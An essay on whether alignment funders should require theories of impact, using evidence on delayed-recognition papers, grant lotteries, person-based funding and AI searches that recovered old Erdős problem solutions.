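The AI Security Institute (AISI) asked every applicant to its Alignment Project for "pathways for impact", which it defined broadly enough to include how the findings would reach other people as well as how they would be applied. The payment terms may be a bigger obstacle to open-ended research. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, subject to reports on milestones, and checks at the end whether the project achieved the agreed outcomes. AISI now says on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

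The Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants to reduce catastrophic risks, put the question most directly. Its application form asked what impact the project would have on the world and "what is the path to impact?" (Elizabeth 2023, *Grant applications and grand narratives*). The fund has since closed. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and is "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure", according to EA Funds' page on it. But a fund that tolerates failure may still be intolerant of delay, because it may want to find out quickly which projects have failed.

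The AI Risk Mitigation Fund comes closest to stating a compromise. In *Our grantmaking process*, its grantmakers say they are most excited by a clear theory of change but will still fund good projects when "the case for impact is more vague".

### What researchers say about theories of impact

Much of the recent dispute concerns interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained why their team at Google DeepMind had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They now recommend starting most projects from a theory of change, which means picking a goal that would help advanced AI go well, then finding a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards it.

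The team's main evidence is their own experience with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. They spent much of 2024 on this method and judged progress largely by how accurately the parts reproduced the original activity, but they learned far more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built from these parts would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false.

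This is good evidence for testing ideas early but weaker evidence for requiring a theory of impact. The team already had a theory of impact for sparse autoencoders. They thought an interpretable account of any activity in a model would make much other research easier. But they lacked a test that could have shown them sooner that the method was less useful than they hoped.

Nanda and colleagues also allow for curiosity-driven research. A researcher can explore freely for a limited time, often about two weeks, and then look for a task that validates the findings. They accept that undirected basic science might produce the most important insights, and they want some fraction of the field to pursue it, but they think too many researchers already do so because they enjoy it.

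In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo objected that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs in advance. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, made a similar point about Galileo in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). In his telling, the Venetian senate doubled Galileo's salary because his telescope could spot distant ships, and Galileo then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use.

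A reader replied that Galileo had been trying to settle the great scientific questions of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the passage. The correction matters for funding because Galileo could have told another astronomer what he hoped to learn about the planets, even if he could not have told the senate what it would gain.

All three men became famous for this work soon after publishing it, so they aren't examples of delayed recognition. Their cases suggest that scientists can't foresee the practical consequences of a discovery. But a funder who asked other scientists whether the question was important might well have supported them. All three cases are also successes, and we don't know how many equally curious people found nothing.

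Rohin Shah replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work, so researchers who think such work can succeed should favour it. Even if most progress does come from incremental work, that doesn't show that such work achieves more per researcher, because most researchers do it. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post from December 2024, gives the opposing view. It compares most AI safety researchers to a man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

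Another commenter on the post pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that now worries alignment researchers. Alignment funders therefore have more reason than funders of pure mathematics to ask about a project's consequences. A useless mathematics paper wastes a grant, but an alignment project could make AI more capable without making it safer.

*What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research, starts from the same worry and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that people can easily imagine a future in which their favourite project reduces risk. One of its examples is WebGPT, a system OpenAI was building in 2021 to let a language model browse the internet. One justification was that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose release brought billions of dollars into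 AI development.

If theories of impact are that easy to write, requiring one won't stop many bad projects. It also won't exclude many good ones, which makes this criticism hard to reconcile with the argument from sleeping beauties. The exception is good projects whose applicants are unwilling to exaggerate. Elizabeth says she felt an urge to claim more impact than she believed in, then wanted to give up on the application. She worries that the question favours people who feel no need to be truthful and puts off those who underrate their own work.

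A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund replied that most applicants don't seem to read the question as a demand for a grand story, and that he knew of no earlier complaints. But anyone the question deterred from applying would be unlikely to complain to the fund. Seth Herd, a researcher who has worked mostly on US government grants, defended the question. He said those grants require little explicit reasoning about impact, so reviewers fund whatever sounds good to people already doing similar work. If he is right, dropping the question could make it harder for an outsider to win a grant.

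### Five premises

The case for relaxing impact scrutiny because of sleeping beauties depends on five claims:

1. Some valuable work goes unrecognised for years.
2. Reviewers can't tell it from the rest.
3. Demanding a theory of impact selects against it.
4. Alignment resembles the fields where this happens.
5. The payoff comes in time to matter.

Some valuable work goes unrecognised for years, but few papers are known to follow this pattern. Even under fairly generous tests, sleeping beauties made up about 0.08% of medical papers and at most 0.25% of computer science papers. These figures leave out valuable papers that are never recognised, and nobody knows how many of those there are. A funder can therefore accept that some good work will be overlooked without concluding that its own reviewers miss much of it.

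### Whether reviewers can tell

Alignment funders admit they have some difficulty recognising good work. Open Philanthropy warned that it "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals" in three of its 21 areas: new AI designs that would be easier to understand, foundational research on agency and intelligence, and moonshots. It set a high bar in all three and encouraged applicants to choose another area if they could.

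A high bar makes sense if most proposals in an area are poor and the funder can't tell which. It will also reject some good ones, and many of the least conventional ideas are probably in these three areas. But the warning is about one funder's staff. Specialists might be able to judge the same proposals, although they have their own biases, as Boudreau and colleagues found in medicine.

The claim that reviewers can't recognise this work also limits how much a funder could gain by dropping the requirement. If reviewers couldn't tell a future sleeping beauty from other proposals, they would pick it no more often than chance. The Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800 applications, so a random draw would have given each proposal less than a 7.5% chance. Expecting better odds means assuming that reviewers can recognise promising work when the applicant doesn't explain its impact.

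### Whether their authors could have made a case

Many sleeping beauties had an obvious use when they came out, including Hummers and Offeman's recipe for graphite oxide and Matthews and colleagues' method for estimating insulin resistance. Grant applications for this work could have included good theories of impact. About half of van Raan's physics cases were also application-oriented. Readers neglected these papers after publication, so it is hard to blame that neglect on a grant form that asks for a theory of impact.

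Purely theoretical papers such as Romans's are harder to defend in this way. Even the applied papers often became important for something other than their stated purpose. The most extreme cases that Ke and colleagues found got most of their citations from other fields. Zachary could have explained to an anthropology funder why it is useful to know how a karate club breaks up, but not how his data would help people test algorithms for finding communities in networks.

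This may not matter much to a general science funder, because an applicant only needs a plausible use and any other use is a bonus. But an alignment funder pays for one kind of benefit, so it could reject a proposal whose value for alignment isn't visible yet, however good the case for its value elsewhere. Similarly, Zachary's anthropological case would not have persuaded a funder who cared only about computer methods, even though that is where his data became most useful.

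Most such research would probably never reach an alignment funder. The researchers would see it as mathematics or economics and apply to someone who funds those subjects. If its relevance to alignment became clear later, somebody could write a theory of impact for it. The AI Security Institute has funded several projects that look like this. In one, economists led by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli will test a training method that Silverstein developed earlier with G. Bruno De Luca. The method follows a known probability distribution, which might make the results of training easier to predict and steer.

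These grants show that a funder can ask about impact and still support quite theoretical work, but not how many similar proposals failed. AISI helped only the 101 shortlisted applicants with their theories of change, though such help should be especially useful to people from other fields. By then it had turned down about 700 applications, partly based on how actionable they were. A good idea with a poorly explained use could easily have been among them.

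So the requirement probably selects against some theoretical research, particularly when its use for alignment is indirect. Sleeping beauties are weak evidence for this, because so many of them would have met it.

### How far alignment resembles other fields

Alignment is too young for anyone to know how common delayed recognition is there. Van Raan's test with a ten-year sleep needs 14 years of citations, so with data up to the end of 2025 it could only find papers from 2012 or earlier. With a five-year sleep, it could find papers from as late as 2017. But the field was small then, and much of today's empirical work on language models had not begun, so finding no sleeping beauties among those papers would tell us very little.

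The major counts of sleeping beauties don't separate alignment from other research. The closest study is probably Hu and colleagues' on artificial intelligence, but it only covers papers published through 2010 and didn't measure how common sleeping beauties are.

Citation indexes also cover much of the field's writing poorly. Nanda and colleagues published their proposal on a forum, and Ngo objected in a comment underneath it. *What just happened?* traces an important change in the field's thinking to Paul Christiano's public writings, including several blog posts. It also mentions a long, unreleased document from around 2018 in which Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, argued that AI would improve mainly through more computing power. A forum post could be widely read but have almost no citations in Web of Science, so it might look like a sleeping beauty if academics started citing it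 later.

Some research never becomes public. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI companies increasingly do the safety work that universities might once have done. If a company keeps a result private, outsiders may have to rediscover it, and no citation record will show the delay.

The comparison with other fields also depends on the kind of alignment research. Mathematical work on agents or on how networks learn somewhat resembles algorithms and theory, where Dey and colleagues found the highest rate of sleeping beauties in computer science. Recognition might also have to wait until there are AI systems to test the work on, much as the 1994 paper on silicon sheets had to wait for graphene. Experiments on a particular language model seem less likely to be recognized ten years late, because few people will still be using that model. The methods from those experiments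 could still be useful, as Zachary's data were.

Delayed recognition may therefore be more common in some areas of alignment than in medicine, and less common in others. This is a guess based on the nature of the work, and the medical rate used below is only a convenient starting point.

### Whether the payoff would come in time

Open Philanthropy expected a typical project to last between six months and two years. If a two-year project began now and its paper came out at the end of 2028, a five-year sleep would last until late 2033 and a ten-year sleep until late 2038. The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", expects the most important changes much sooner. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026, all the authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even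 the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds of this happening before 2029. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasts could change again, but they would have to be wrong by about six years for even a paper with a five-year sleep to be recognized in time to help with the first such systems.

Open Philanthropy had already noted that fundamental research often takes years or decades to produce useful techniques, and had given three reasons why such research might still help. AI might take many years to reach dangerous levels of ability, or society might decide to slow it down. If neither happens, AI assistants might do much of the remaining research.

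The last possibility could shorten the sleeping period, because an AI assistant could search old papers for useful ideas far faster than people can. But it would also make neglected papers less necessary. If AI could work out a paper's result in a week, already having the paper would save only a week. Mendel's paper could have saved biologists up to 34 years, because nobody else worked out his laws in that time.

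Late recognition is most valuable if AI progress is slow, or if AI can find and use old ideas but could not easily generate them itself. A funder who expects neither should give most weight to research that people can use within a few years.

### A break-even example

Suppose a funder can spend the same amount on an ordinary grant or on a project that will be worthless unless it succeeds late. Let *p* be the chance of late success, *q* the chance that it comes in time if it happens, and *V* its value, measured in average ordinary grants. The two choices are equally good when

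p × q × V = 1

A medical paper has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of waking after five quiet years. If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and there is no danger of arriving too late, so that *q* is 1, the payoff has to be 1,000 times that of an ordinary grant.

A reviewer who can spot some promising projects improves the odds of success. If the reviewer's signal multiplies the odds by 2.7, as Dey and colleagues' machine did, they rise from 1:999 to 2.7:999. The chance of success is then about 1 in 370, so the payoff has to be about 370 times that of an ordinary grant. Any chance that the payoff comes too late raises the required payoff, with or without the reviewer's signal.

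| Chance that a late success comes in time | Payoff needed without a signal | Payoff needed with a signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1,000 | 370 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 740 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 3,700 |

Requiring a late success to be worth 1,000 ordinary grants is less demanding than it sounds, because the value of an ordinary grant is an average that includes failures. If nine out of ten ordinary grants achieve nothing, a late success has to be worth only 100 ordinary successes. The required value also falls if the funder is running out of good ordinary projects. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, EA Funds says it is betting that "a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive". If it does, the alternative to a long shot may be a fairly weak ordinary grant rather than an average one.

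The importance of preventing an AI catastrophe raises the value of ordinary alignment grants as well as long shots, so it is not enough to justify funding a long shot. A late success would have to be much more likely than an ordinary grant to prevent a catastrophe, or contribute far more to preventing one.

The starting figure of 1 in 1,000 is also generous in one respect, because it counts any medical paper that went from at most one citation a year to at least five. Most of those are surely not worth 1,000 other projects. If only a tenth of late successes were valuable and the rest were worth little, each valuable one would have to be worth close to 10,000 ordinary grants.

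### Why proposals differ from ignored papers

The example treats a grant proposal as if it were a paper that people had already ignored for five years. Such a paper can only succeed late, while proposed research could still succeed early or late. Only about 0.4% of the well-cited papers in Glänzel and colleagues' study had gone uncited for their first five years. If alignment is at all similar, most of the good research that a funder rejects would have found readers fairly quickly.

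This changes the calculation a great deal. Suppose a proposal with no convincing theory of impact has a 2% chance of succeeding promptly and a 0.1% chance of succeeding late, and that both kinds of success are equally valuable. Ignoring the risk of arriving too late, a success would then have to be worth about 48 ordinary grants to justify the funding, rather than 1,000. Leaving out the late successes would raise that only to 50. The 2% is invented, but the case for funding such a proposal would depend almost entirely on whether the real chance of prompt success is closer to 2% or to zero.

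Proposals are also riskier than ignored papers because a proposed project may produce nothing, while the research behind a paper is already finished. Applicants are a selected group too, since they think their work is relevant and chose to apply, so their chance of late success could be higher or lower than that of medical papers.

Giving an ignored paper a second chance is also much cheaper than funding another project. Someone can read a paper in an afternoon, whereas the Alignment Project's 60 grants averaged about £450,000 each. Suppose it had also funded the roughly 740 applications it turned down, at the same average cost, and each had produced one paper with a 1-in-1,000 chance of late success. It would have spent about £330 million more, and the expected number of late successes would have been 0.74. If each project had produced five such papers, the expected number would have been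 about four, and most of those successes might still have come too late.

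## Ways to support or recover overlooked work without predicting it

Funding every rejected proposal would cost too much, but a funder can choose some of them, or choose people instead of proposals, without predicting how useful the research will be. It can also look for value in existing papers and try to get people to notice them sooner.

### Long grants to people

The best-known evidence for funding people rather than projects comes from American biomedicine. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, supports selected scientists for about five years at a time, usually renews them at least once and lets them change direction. The standard NIH grant pays for a specified project for three to five years, and reviewers often want preliminary results. In 1980, NIH reviewers urged Mario Capecchi to drop a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells because they thought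 it had almost no chance of working. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 early-career prize winners in the same fields who still needed other grants, especially from the NIH. The prize winners were weighted to resemble the HHMI scientists. On the study's preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number in the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as expected if they were taking more risks. Their lead in output appeared only after four or five years, so an early review could easily have missed it.

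HHMI does not choose its scientists at random, though. Universities nominate them, and a jury looks for people who have already published a high-impact paper independently of their mentors. Azoulay and colleagues could match the two groups on publications and funding, but not on whatever the jury learned from the nominees' plans. They concede that the jury might be good at spotting scientists who were about to do important work anyway. The extra failures count against the idea that HHMI simply picks the best people, but a jury that picked talented risk-takers would produce the same pattern. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true". HHMI scientists also had more money and published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded ones.

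Funding people rather than projects means judging the person, which favours scientists whom their field already admires. Azoulay and colleagues dropped 45 prize winners from the comparison because they had almost no chance of an HHMI appointment, mainly for lack of a high-impact paper since starting their own labs. A scientist whose best paper was still overlooked would have looked much the same. Long grants are therefore unlikely to reach someone who has already written a sleeping beauty, though they could help an established scientist write one.

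Some alignment funders do something similar. *What happened to impact markets?*, an account by a founder of the funding platform Manifund, suggests that Coefficient Giving increasingly gives very large sums to organisations such as Redwood Research, which can spend part of the money as they wish. Manifund itself gives budgets to individual "regrantors", who make grants on their own judgement. Its *Reviewing AI safety regranting* describes an early grant to a team working on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. The team went on to found an organisation, Timaeus, and raised much more money elsewhere. This is Manifund's own account of one of its successes, and recognition came quickly. Four regrantors also had to see the work's promise, so the programme still relied on judgement, though by different people.

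### Lotteries among fundable proposals

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and the winners are then drawn at random from those. This makes the most sense if reviewers can reject bad proposals but can't rank the good ones, which is how some critics interpret the NIH's scores.

Suppose reviewers consider 200 of 800 proposals fundable and there is money for 60. A strange proposal ranked 150th would get nothing if funding followed the ranking, but would have a 30% chance in a lottery among the 200. The top-ranked proposal would also have a 30% chance, so most of the reviewers' favourites would lose. A funder can protect some of them by funding the top few outright and drawing lots only among proposals near the cutoff. But a lottery doesn't help proposals that reviewers reject at the first stage, and these probably include some of the most unusual ones,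 given how reviewers have marked down very novel ideas.

The Austrian Science Fund has used a lottery since 2019 in its 1000 Ideas programme, which gives €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years of risky research. Its board screens anonymous applications, an international jury selects the fundable ones, and the final choice among these is partly random. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation of the programme by the consultancy Technopolis. Applicants' success depended less on their past citations, and more on signs of novelty and interdisciplinary work, than it did in the fund's ordinary grants. The projects' citations also varied more, and about a quarter of award holders said they had not achieved their original aims.

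Vingre credits the lottery with changing what gets funded, but this is hard to establish by comparing 1000 Ideas with ordinary grants, because 1000 Ideas also hides applicants' names and asks for risky ideas. Anonymity alone could weaken the link with past citations. A random draw can at most stop a final ranking from penalising novelty, so some of the effect probably comes from the applicants and the jury.

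In 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand began choosing winners from a shortlist by lottery, which allowed researchers to compare winners with very similar losers. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*. Philip Clarke, a member of the team, called the results inconclusive on whether funding affects later output, writing on the website of HERC, Oxford's health economics centre. A clear result would have shown how a grant affects output, but not whether a lottery chooses better projects than a panel. The average follow-up was also too short to capture a paper that goes unnoticed for five years before being recognised.

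The British Academy awards its £10,000 grants in the humanities and social sciences by lottery among applications that its fellows have judged good enough. Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial* reports that the academy wanted a simple, transparent process that took less of assessors' time. Many more scholars from ethnic minority backgrounds have applied and won since the change, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). This is good evidence that a lottery can change who gets funded, but little evidence of how it affects the research. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries*, a guide from a coalition that promotes reform of research assessment, says the effects of lotteries remain "largely unknown". No major alignment funder appears to have tried a lottery.

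### A share of the budget exempt from impact statements

A funder could also reserve part of its budget for research that needs no theory of impact. The closest evidence again comes from 1000 Ideas. Vingre argues for keeping it separate from ordinary grants because a dedicated programme makes failure acceptable. Researchers told the evaluators that they felt more comfortable proposing speculative ideas and felt less pressure to make them look safe. Reviewers still had to judge whether an idea was scientifically plausible and worth exploring, but they did not need a confident forecast.

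Open Philanthropy invited applicants to propose moonshots in alignment, but it asked them for a stronger case than other applicants. If the AI Security Institute had reserved a tenth of the Alignment Project's grant money, the reserve could have paid for about six projects of average cost. With so few projects, a late success would be very unlikely, so the reserve would have to be justified mainly by early successes.

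An exemption would favour theorists, and newcomers who can explain a question better than they can explain its use for alignment. It would also attract weak proposals, so the funder would need some other standard, such as scientific interest, and reviewers who could apply it.

### Paying after the value is clear

A funder could wait and pay for work that has already turned out well. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Katja Grace tried this in 2015 with the Impact Purchase, which bought certificates for a share of the impact of finished projects. In *Projections vs. Evaluations* (2015), they argued that this saves funders the work of predicting results and checking up on grantees, and rewards people for results rather than for raising money. *Rounds 1 – 5* (2015) describes purchases that included research blog posts, translation and outreach. The main difficulty is that somebody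 has to pay for the work before it succeeds. Christiano and Grace acknowledged that large projects often can't start unless a funder makes a prediction.

Investors could provide that money in return for a share of any later payment, an arrangement called an impact market. Manifund's founders set out to create one and ran a small first round of forecasting projects. They had nothing else to do for the six months the grantees were working, so they turned to regranting. The Long-Term Future Fund was among the funders that signed up as possible buyers for a later round in 2024.

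Manifund's founder still thinks impact markets are the best way to coordinate philanthropy at large scale, but says the plan to prove it through small tests "didn't pan out". At that size the markets were not worth the complication, because few people had the skill to invest well and coordination took too much effort. A commenter added that the promise of later payment is a weak incentive unless people are sure somebody will pay. Nobody signed up when the founder proposed a session on impact markets at a conference whose speakers included Christiano.

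Delayed recognition makes the problem much worse. Suppose an investor wants a return of 10% a year and expects to wait ten years. Each pound invested has to pay back about £2.60 if success is certain. If the chance of success is 1 in 1,000, each pound has to pay back about £2,600 when a project succeeds, so a £50,000 project would need an eventual payment of about £130 million. The investor would also have to trust that a buyer would still exist by then.

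With retroactive payment, the final funder doesn't need to make a forecast, but investors do. Without investors, the system favours people who can afford to work unpaid. Prizes for finished papers are simpler and could reward an author whose work has only just been recognised, but they come too late to fund the research.

### Paying people to reread old work

New grants don't help papers that are already in print. Works in Progress uses the information scientist Don Swanson's phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for published results that remain largely unknown. In his best-known example, from 1986, Swanson connected two medical literatures. One reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment.

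A funder could pay for reviews that look for such links, or that explain one field's methods to another. Such reviews would suit the most extreme sleeping beauties, since they mostly found their readers in other fields. Replication would help more with results that people have noticed but don't believe, such as the memory-transfer experiments that Stent discussed. A failed replication would also save others from following a false lead.

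Rita Barradas Barata, then director of evaluation at the Brazilian agency Capes, told Pesquisa FAPESP that agencies were discussing whether to "prospect" for underestimated topics. Jian Wang, who led the study of novel papers in short citation windows, told the magazine that agencies did not need to favour little-cited researchers. He thought judging each proposal on its merits was enough, though he admitted this is hard.

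No agency seems to have measured what prospecting would produce, but by a rough calculation it could be cheap. About one in 820 quiet medical papers later woke. Someone who spent half a day on each paper could read 820 in 410 working days, or a little under two years, which might well cost less than the Alignment Project's average grant of £450,000. But the reader would still have to recognise the right paper among the 820, and nobody has shown that this is possible. Prospecting therefore needs at least as much judgement as reviewing proposals, although the reader can check a finished result instead of guessing whether a plan will work. It would probably favour papers close to what the reader already knows.

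### What AI searches have recovered

Language models can read far more papers than people can, and the best-documented cases of them finding forgotten results are in mathematics. Paul Erdős, a mathematician who died in 1996, left thousands of questions in papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website. The site may mark a problem "open" only because nobody has found a published answer. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved", some because visitors found old proofs.

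In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published answers to ten of the open problems. Scientific American reports that the search began when the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney put one problem into ChatGPT and got a reference back. He and Mark Sellke, who was working at OpenAI, then found answers to nine more. A keyword search would probably have missed some of them. One answer was a side remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and the main work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. Another followed from a more general theorem in a paper that did not mention Erdős or his question.

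Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind system on all 700 problems then listed as open. Mathematicians were able to grade 200 of its most promising answers. They found that 137 were wrong and another 50 were correct only for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend. The other 13 include both old and new answers:

| What the system did | Problems |
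| --- | --- |
| Found a published solution | 5 |
| Worked out a solution that people later found in print | 3 |
| Solved one part of a problem, apparently for the first time | 3 |
| Solved a whole problem, apparently for the first time | 2 |

Only the first row clearly shows old work being recovered. In the second, the system seems to have produced its own proofs, but the ideas might have come from its training data without it being able to identify the source. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". The mathematicians found it hardest to check whether a solution had already been published and whether it answered the intended question. As they checked, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five.

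Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, made the same mistake in public on Christmas morning 2025, when he posted what he believed was the first solution to an Erdős problem produced entirely by a language model. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that within hours someone pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper.

Models have since proved results that are certainly new. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests this ability separately, using 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and that Bloom chose partly for their difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them with a budget of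 $300 per problem. That score doesn't measure how well a model can find old answers, the skill that matters for recovering neglected papers.

The recovered answers may not be valuable. Feng and colleagues think the problems they settled had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, and that the right expert would have found any of them easy. One answer was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. The searches also began with a precise question, while many sleeping beauties are overlooked because nobody has thought of the question yet. In 1995, for example, nobody was looking for a recipe that would help make graphene.

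For a field that can list its questions precisely, though, this is the cheapest of these measures and needs the least forecasting. Somebody has to write the questions and experts have to check the answers, but nobody has to guess which old paper will matter. Alignment researchers could keep a list like Bloom's for their more mathematical problems, but it would help much less with questions they can't yet state clearly.

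### Whether AI tools narrow attention

AI tools could also make neglect worse by sending everyone to the same well-known papers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citation sentences from 1,746 recent papers on language processing and asked six models to fill the gaps with real references. Depending on the model, the papers chosen to support a claim had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors had chosen. The models also preferred older papers, but their preference for highly cited work means this does little to help old papers that have been ignored. They were less narrow than people in one respect, since at most 1.6% of their citations went to the citing paper's own authors or their direct collaborators, compared with 7–10% for humans.

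Those models chose references without an author to overrule them. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied actual use and found a small shift the other way. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to Bing in 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened more books, and newer and less-cited papers, than people who came through Google. Authors who began writing with language models also cited work that was 0.38 years younger on average and had about 2% fewer citations. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that the tools caused these changes, and their data end in June 2024. A shift towards newer papers wouldn't help most sleeping beauties, though the extra attention to books might recover some old results.

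Different AI models tend to overlook the same papers, which is a more serious problem for anyone using AI to find neglected work. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, gave eleven models random sets of 30 papers on one machine-learning topic and let them cite up to ten. The models saw real titles and abstracts, but false authors and dates and no citation counts. The most cited tenth of the papers received 23–30% of the citations, compared with 16% if the models had chosen at random. Models from different companies tended to cite the same papers, and even the best mixture of models still had 55% of the excess concentration.

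Eight experts who did part of the same task spread their citations about as evenly as chance would. This suggests that a funder can't replace a varied group of readers with several AI models. It doesn't prove that the experts chose better, since some papers may have been more useful than others, and one person did most of the work. The limit of ten citations also mattered a great deal. In trial runs without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no different from chance. Someone searching for overlooked work should therefore ask a model for every relevant paper, not the best ten, and then find people to read them.
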